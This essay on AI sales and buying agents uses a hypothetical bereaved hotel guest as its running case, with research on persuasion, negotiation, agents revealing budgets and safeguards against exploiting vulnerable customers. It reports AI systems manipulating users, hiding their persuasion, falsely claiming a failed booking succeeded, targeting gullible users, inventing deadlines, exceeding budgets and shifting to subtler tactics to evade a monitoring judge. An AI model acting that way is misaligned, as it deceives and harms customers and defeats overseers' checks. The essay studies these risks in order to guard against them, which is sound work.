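Exemptions for open discounts avoid much of this loss, but only for people in groups that a shop can name. A poor customer who is not a student, a veteran or a pensioner may get a coupon today because software predicts that they won't buy at full price. A shop that can only use simple, published criteria may not find a way to offer them a discount.

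NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, proposed prohibiting only the use of personal data to raise prices above a baseline, which would have still allowed personalised coupons. This discount-only rule protects people in need only if the law also stops sellers from inflating the baseline.

How much shoppers would lose from a ban therefore depends on the product. Supermarkets rely heavily on coupons, so a ban there would threaten more discounts, and the best evidence of varying grocery prices, from Instacart, suggests random tests rather than surcharges on people in need. Emergency taxis and hotel rooms for funerals are a better target, because few people depend on a personal coupon to afford them and a surcharge is hard to avoid. New York City's bill would cover these purchases, but New Jersey's act does not.

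## Sales agents that negotiate in conversation

The booking site in Marta's case had to infer her situation from her browsing. If she books by chatting with a sales agent, she may tell it that she is going to her father's funeral. An agent built on a large language model can interpret that message even if nobody trained it on bereaved customers, and it can respond in ways other than changing the price.

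Suppose a rule caps every room at its reference price, €120 for a standard room and €180 for a superior one. The agent tells Marta that standard rooms can be noisy, that she will need her sleep before such a hard day, and that superior rooms are going fast. She pays €180, just as she did when the site personalised the price, but this time the price is within the cap. The agent could also have not mentioned the standard room, or sold her breakfast and insurance. A penalty on mark-ups or a discount-only rule would not prevent any of this either, because everything sells at its ordinary price.

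### Selling by argument

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well this works on people. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book that they expected to receive. A random fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others chatted with one of five leading models of the time.

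| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| First in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

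Chatting made little difference until the model had an instruction to persuade. The labels barely helped, and their effect was not statistically significant.

The models rarely made things up. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding warnings to the other books and describing those books briefly and flatly, so a ban on false statements would still allow much of the steering. The readers were choosing cheap books and were not in distress, so the experiment doesn't show that vulnerable people are easier to steer.

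*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) examines a matchmaking service whose customers are parents making large financial decisions under emotional pressure. The human sellers all used scarcity to create urgency, and some elderly parents with limited digital skills bought impulsively late at night. Half of what the paper calls its "golden" conversations showed problems with trust after the purchase, and 43% mentioned refunds. An AI agent that learned from such conversations could pick up the same tactics.

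AI companies have a growing motive to sell through conversation. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's advertising in ChatGPT had reached an annualised $1 billion by the end of August 2026. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short instruction from the user removed the effect of sponsored recommendations in all 12 models tested, though the paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception. But someone too upset to compare hotels is unlikely to think of adding such an instruction.

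### What a buying agent gives away

Marta could avoid the sales talk by sending a buying agent, but the agent may reveal what she would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) ran 720 dialogues in which one copy of the model Claude Haiku 4.5 shopped for headphones and another sold them. In half, the buying agent had a description of its user, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile. The researchers assigned each description a willingness to pay between $50 and $500 but did not tell the agent the figure. In the other half, the agent had a dollar budget and instructions to keep it secret. A third copy of the model then read each dialogue and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

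The estimate rose by $1.00 for each extra dollar of assigned willingness to pay when the agent had a description, but by only 21 cents when it had a secret budget. For buyers with a $500 budget, the estimate averaged $222, compared with $510 for the audiophile, who was also assigned $500.

Deleting the user's job, hobbies, possessions and finances from the finished dialogues hardly helped. The estimate still rose by 93 cents per dollar, because the agent's behaviour also revealed what its user was like. The student's agent expressed concern about a $40 difference between two pairs, while the audiophile's asked technical questions and accepted the top price without complaint. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence and argue that no instruction can prevent it, since an agent that represents its user faithfully has to shop like that user.

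That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which did not test telling an agent with a description to shop neutrally. Some edited dialogues also kept obvious clues, such as a request for something "reasonably priced". The amounts were the researchers' idea of what each type of person would pay, not what real people had paid. Still, a seller can't protect customers just by deleting a few sensitive words from a conversation before its pricing software processes it.

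Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automated but Risky Game* that many buying agents revealed their budgets when sellers asked, even though they had been instructed to avoid doing so. Sellers then based their offers on the budget, and some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price.

### Unequal agents

Zhu and colleagues also had nine models negotiate with one another over electronics, vehicles and property. When a weaker model bought from a strong one, the buyer paid about 2% more than when both sides used the strong model. When a weaker model sold to a strong one, the seller received 9.5% less on average. One of the weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget in almost 12% of cases when buying, and such breaches were more common when the budget was low.

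These models are now old. A more recent study of business contracts, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), covers 9,840 negotiations and suggests that better models make far fewer serious errors. The basic models it tested accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with at most 0.6% for the more capable ones. How the gains were divided still depended heavily on which models were negotiating.

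Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real belongings. Agents for 69 employees bought and sold items such as a snowboard and a broken bicycle. In the version that counted, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions, some people had the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and others had Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. If poorer people have weaker agents, they could lose money on many purchases without seeing any reason to complain.

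### Agents as targets

A buying agent has different weaknesses from a person who is grieving or panicking. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market that tests agents against tactics including psychological persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the agent reads). *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites Microsoft's finding that agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

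Affonso simulated what happens when others learn to exploit such biases. Six sellers adjusted how manipulative their product descriptions were and how much they paid for prominence. A platform decided how much weight its ranking gave to quality and to payment. Both sides learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds without communicating with each other.

In the simulation, consumer surplus fell by 27.0% when only the platform learned, rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned, and fell by 37.1% when both learned. It rose when only the sellers learned because the better sellers had higher margins and could afford more persuasion, while the ranking still favoured quality. The sellers' tactics did serious harm only when the platform ranked products purely by payment, which suggests that regulating rankings could matter more than policing every description. The simulated shopper was a formula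 with biases based on earlier tests of language models, so the percentages are not forecasts for real markets.

A buying agent could instead demand proof that the seller is behaving fairly. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows mathematically why the two agents may still fail to agree. Suppose the hotel's agent promises to leave Marta 20% of what the room is worth to her, and her agent insists on 20%. If the hotel's agent estimates that the room is worth €150 to her, it charges €120. But if her agent estimates €140, it will pay at most €112, so there is no deal even though both agents follow the same rule.

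Proof that the hotel kept its promise would not resolve this disagreement. If the hotel proved it had good evidence that Marta values the room highly, her agent might even accept a higher price, although that evidence could be that she is going to a funeral. She also needs proof of which data the hotel used.

In Xie's model, a seller may restrain itself to protect future sales, provided buyers can recognise it next time. This gives little protection to someone attending a funeral in an unfamiliar town, who needs a hotel there only once.

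### Training that finds susceptible people

A sales agent can learn to exploit vulnerable customers without anyone asking it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users.

In one setting, users asked a chatbot for support with problems such as drug use. Only 2% of them were gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change.

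In another setting, the chatbot tried to book travel, but its tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but started talking people out of their trips.

Later work has found similar effects in selling. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, and a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Seller agents in *EvoEmo* (2025), which optimises emotional tactics in price negotiations, learned to invent deadlines and make false claims about a product's condition. Together with Williams and colleagues' work, these results suggest that training on sales alone is risky, though neither shows that a model has singled out real customers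 in distress.

### Writing the objective as an instruction

The simplest safeguard is to tell the agent what it may not do. An instruction for the hotel's agent might read:

> Recommend the cheapest room that meets the needs the customer has stated, and explain what a more expensive one would add. If the customer mentions grief, illness, urgency, debt or confusion, use that information only to offer free help or a lower price. It must not affect which rooms or paid extras you mention, or how hard you sell them. Say that rooms are scarce only if the booking system confirms it. If the customer declines something, do not offer it again.

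Under this instruction, the agent should offer Marta the standard room for €120. It can tell her about the superior room, but can't use the funeral as a reason for her to book it. It can also offer her a bereavement discount or a free late checkout.

A refundable booking for an extra €15 is a harder case. It might help her, because funerals get postponed, but the instruction allows the agent to mention this option only if it would do the same for any other guest with the same booking. A looser rule, allowing any extra that would help a grieving customer, would leave the agent to decide what helps. Williams and colleagues found that their trained models almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

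Instructions can greatly change how a model treats customers. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), models played experts who, like mechanics, know better than their customers what service the customers need. In one version of the market, fraud was widespread when the model had no stated objective or a selfish one, and disappeared when the model was instructed to care about others. Instructions can also work against customers, as in the book experiment, where one instruction to persuade made the chatbot more than twice as successful.

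But training can overcome an instruction. El and Zou's models became more deceptive even when explicitly told to stay truthful. A seller that keeps training its agent on revenue can therefore undermine its own careful instructions.

Instructions about negotiating style may also have little effect on results. In Project Deal, telling agents to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices those sellers had set. An instruction to be gentle might change an agent's tone without changing what its customers pay.

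### Hard limits outside the model

Ordinary software can check what the agent proposes before the customer sees it. It can block any price above the reference price, add compulsory fees to the total, and check the booking system when the agent claims that two rooms are left. Unlike instructions to the agent, these checks work however persuasive the conversation has been.

Negotiation experiments support such checks. Zhu and colleagues' agents were told in writing never to exceed their budgets or sell below cost, yet every model sometimes did. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends automatic profit checks for weaker models, which otherwise sign contracts that lose money.

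A check can enforce only rules that can be defined precisely. It can make the agent show the standard room first, but it can't easily distinguish considerate advice from pressure in a remark like "you will need your sleep". A second language model could judge such remarks, but the filtering experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that an agent trained against such a judge can shift to subtler tactics.

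### Rewarding the agent for satisfied customers

If training on sales causes the problem, the seller could reward the agent for sales that customers don't later regret. *RLHS* (2025) tested a version of this idea by training one model on buyers' immediate ratings and another on ratings that accounted for what buyers would learn later. People who used the second model were more satisfied in hindsight, and 23% of them regretted their purchase, a significantly lower rate than among people who used the first.

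This approach works well for purchases whose faults become obvious, such as a television that lacks a feature the buyer wanted, but less well when the buyer never discovers the alternative. Marta may be grateful for a quiet night and never learn that the standard room was quiet too. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents did not notice that they had done worse.

Refunds are an even poorer measure, because those who most need protection may be the least likely to ask for one. Suppose that persuading a guest to take the superior room earns an extra €60, and that the agent loses €300 of reward for each refund request. If 30% of ordinary guests would ask for a refund, the average penalty for pushing the room on them is €90, so the agent learns to stop. If only 5% of mourners would ask, the average penalty is €15, so it continues to push the room on them.

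The seller could reduce this problem by contacting a random sample of customers, telling them about the cheaper options and asking whether they would choose differently. Even then, regret is an ambiguous measure. After Salvi and colleagues revealed the sponsorship, the share of participants who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. Some who kept their book may have been happy with one they would not have found alone, and others may not have wanted to admit a mistake.

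### Keeping disclosures away from the price

The seller could also split the agent in two. One component talks to Marta and learns about the funeral. The other sets the price and receives only the dates, the type of room and the number of guests. The pricing component has no information about the funeral, so it can't raise her price on that basis.

This works only if very little information passes between the components. Alavi and Nozari's results show that an edited transcript would not be safe. Even a few fields could leak information if the talking component chose them freely, for example by requesting a quote for "urgent" customers. A fixed form would be safer, with one extra field for a bereavement discount that can only lower the price. An outside auditor could check the form, which would give Marta's buying agent the proof about data that it needs.

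The split does not stop the talking component from steering her to the superior room. To prevent that, the seller would also have to hide the profit on each room from that component and stop training it on revenue. Salvi and colleagues suggest a similar separation between recommendations and commercial aims, but their experiment did not test one. A fully separated agent would sell less, so few sellers are likely to adopt one voluntarily.

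### Testing with matched buyers

A seller can test whichever safeguards it chooses by sending the agent pairs of simulated customers who differ only in the distress they disclose. For example, both might need a quiet room on Thursday night and have the same budget, but one says she is going to her cousin's wedding on Friday and the other to her father's funeral. A tourist would be a poor comparison because, unlike a mourner, she could change the date.

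The customers' later messages should follow a fixed script that ends with accepting whatever the agent recommends. A language model playing the mourner freely would probably act the part and give in sooner, so the tester could not tell whether the agent had treated the mourner differently or the mourner had bargained differently. A further round with freely acting customers can then show how much the two effects together cost the customer.

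Suppose 400 pairs produce these results:

| | Wedding guests | Mourners |
|---|---|---|
| Price quoted for the standard room | €120 | €120 |
| Customers never told about the standard room | 20 | 90 |
| Customers advised to take the superior room | 80 | 120 |
| Average cost of following the advice | €132 | €138 |

A check on prices alone would find nothing wrong. The small average gap of €6 comes from an extra 40 mourners whom the agent advised to spend €60 more. With 400 pairs, the difference between 80 and 120 is unlikely to be due to chance.

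The tester also has to look for pressure that doesn't change the bill. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) offers usable definitions of deception (false or self-contradictory factual claims) and manipulation (artificial urgency, guilt-tripping or unfair terms presented as generous). Raters should read transcripts that replace both the wedding and the funeral with "a family event", so that sympathy for the mourner doesn't affect their scores. Kind words and free help should not count against the agent.

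Averages over all customers could hide the problem. If 2% of customers are vulnerable and the agent pressures 80% of them but nobody else, it pressures only 1.6% of customers overall. Matched pairs would reveal this, provided they include the kind of vulnerability the agent exploits. An agent that treats bereaved customers well might still exploit people who are confused about fees, so the seller needs separate pairs for debt, illness, confusion and urgency.

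A sales agent that passes a matched test may fail it later. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that models hardly changed their prices when told that the buyer was in a weak position. Median prices ranged from $225,000 to $235,000 for weak and strong buyers alike. Such models could pass the price part of the test because they bargain crudely, not because their objective restrains them. A more capable model, or the same one after further training on sales, might start to use the buyer's weak position, so the seller should repeat the test after every update.
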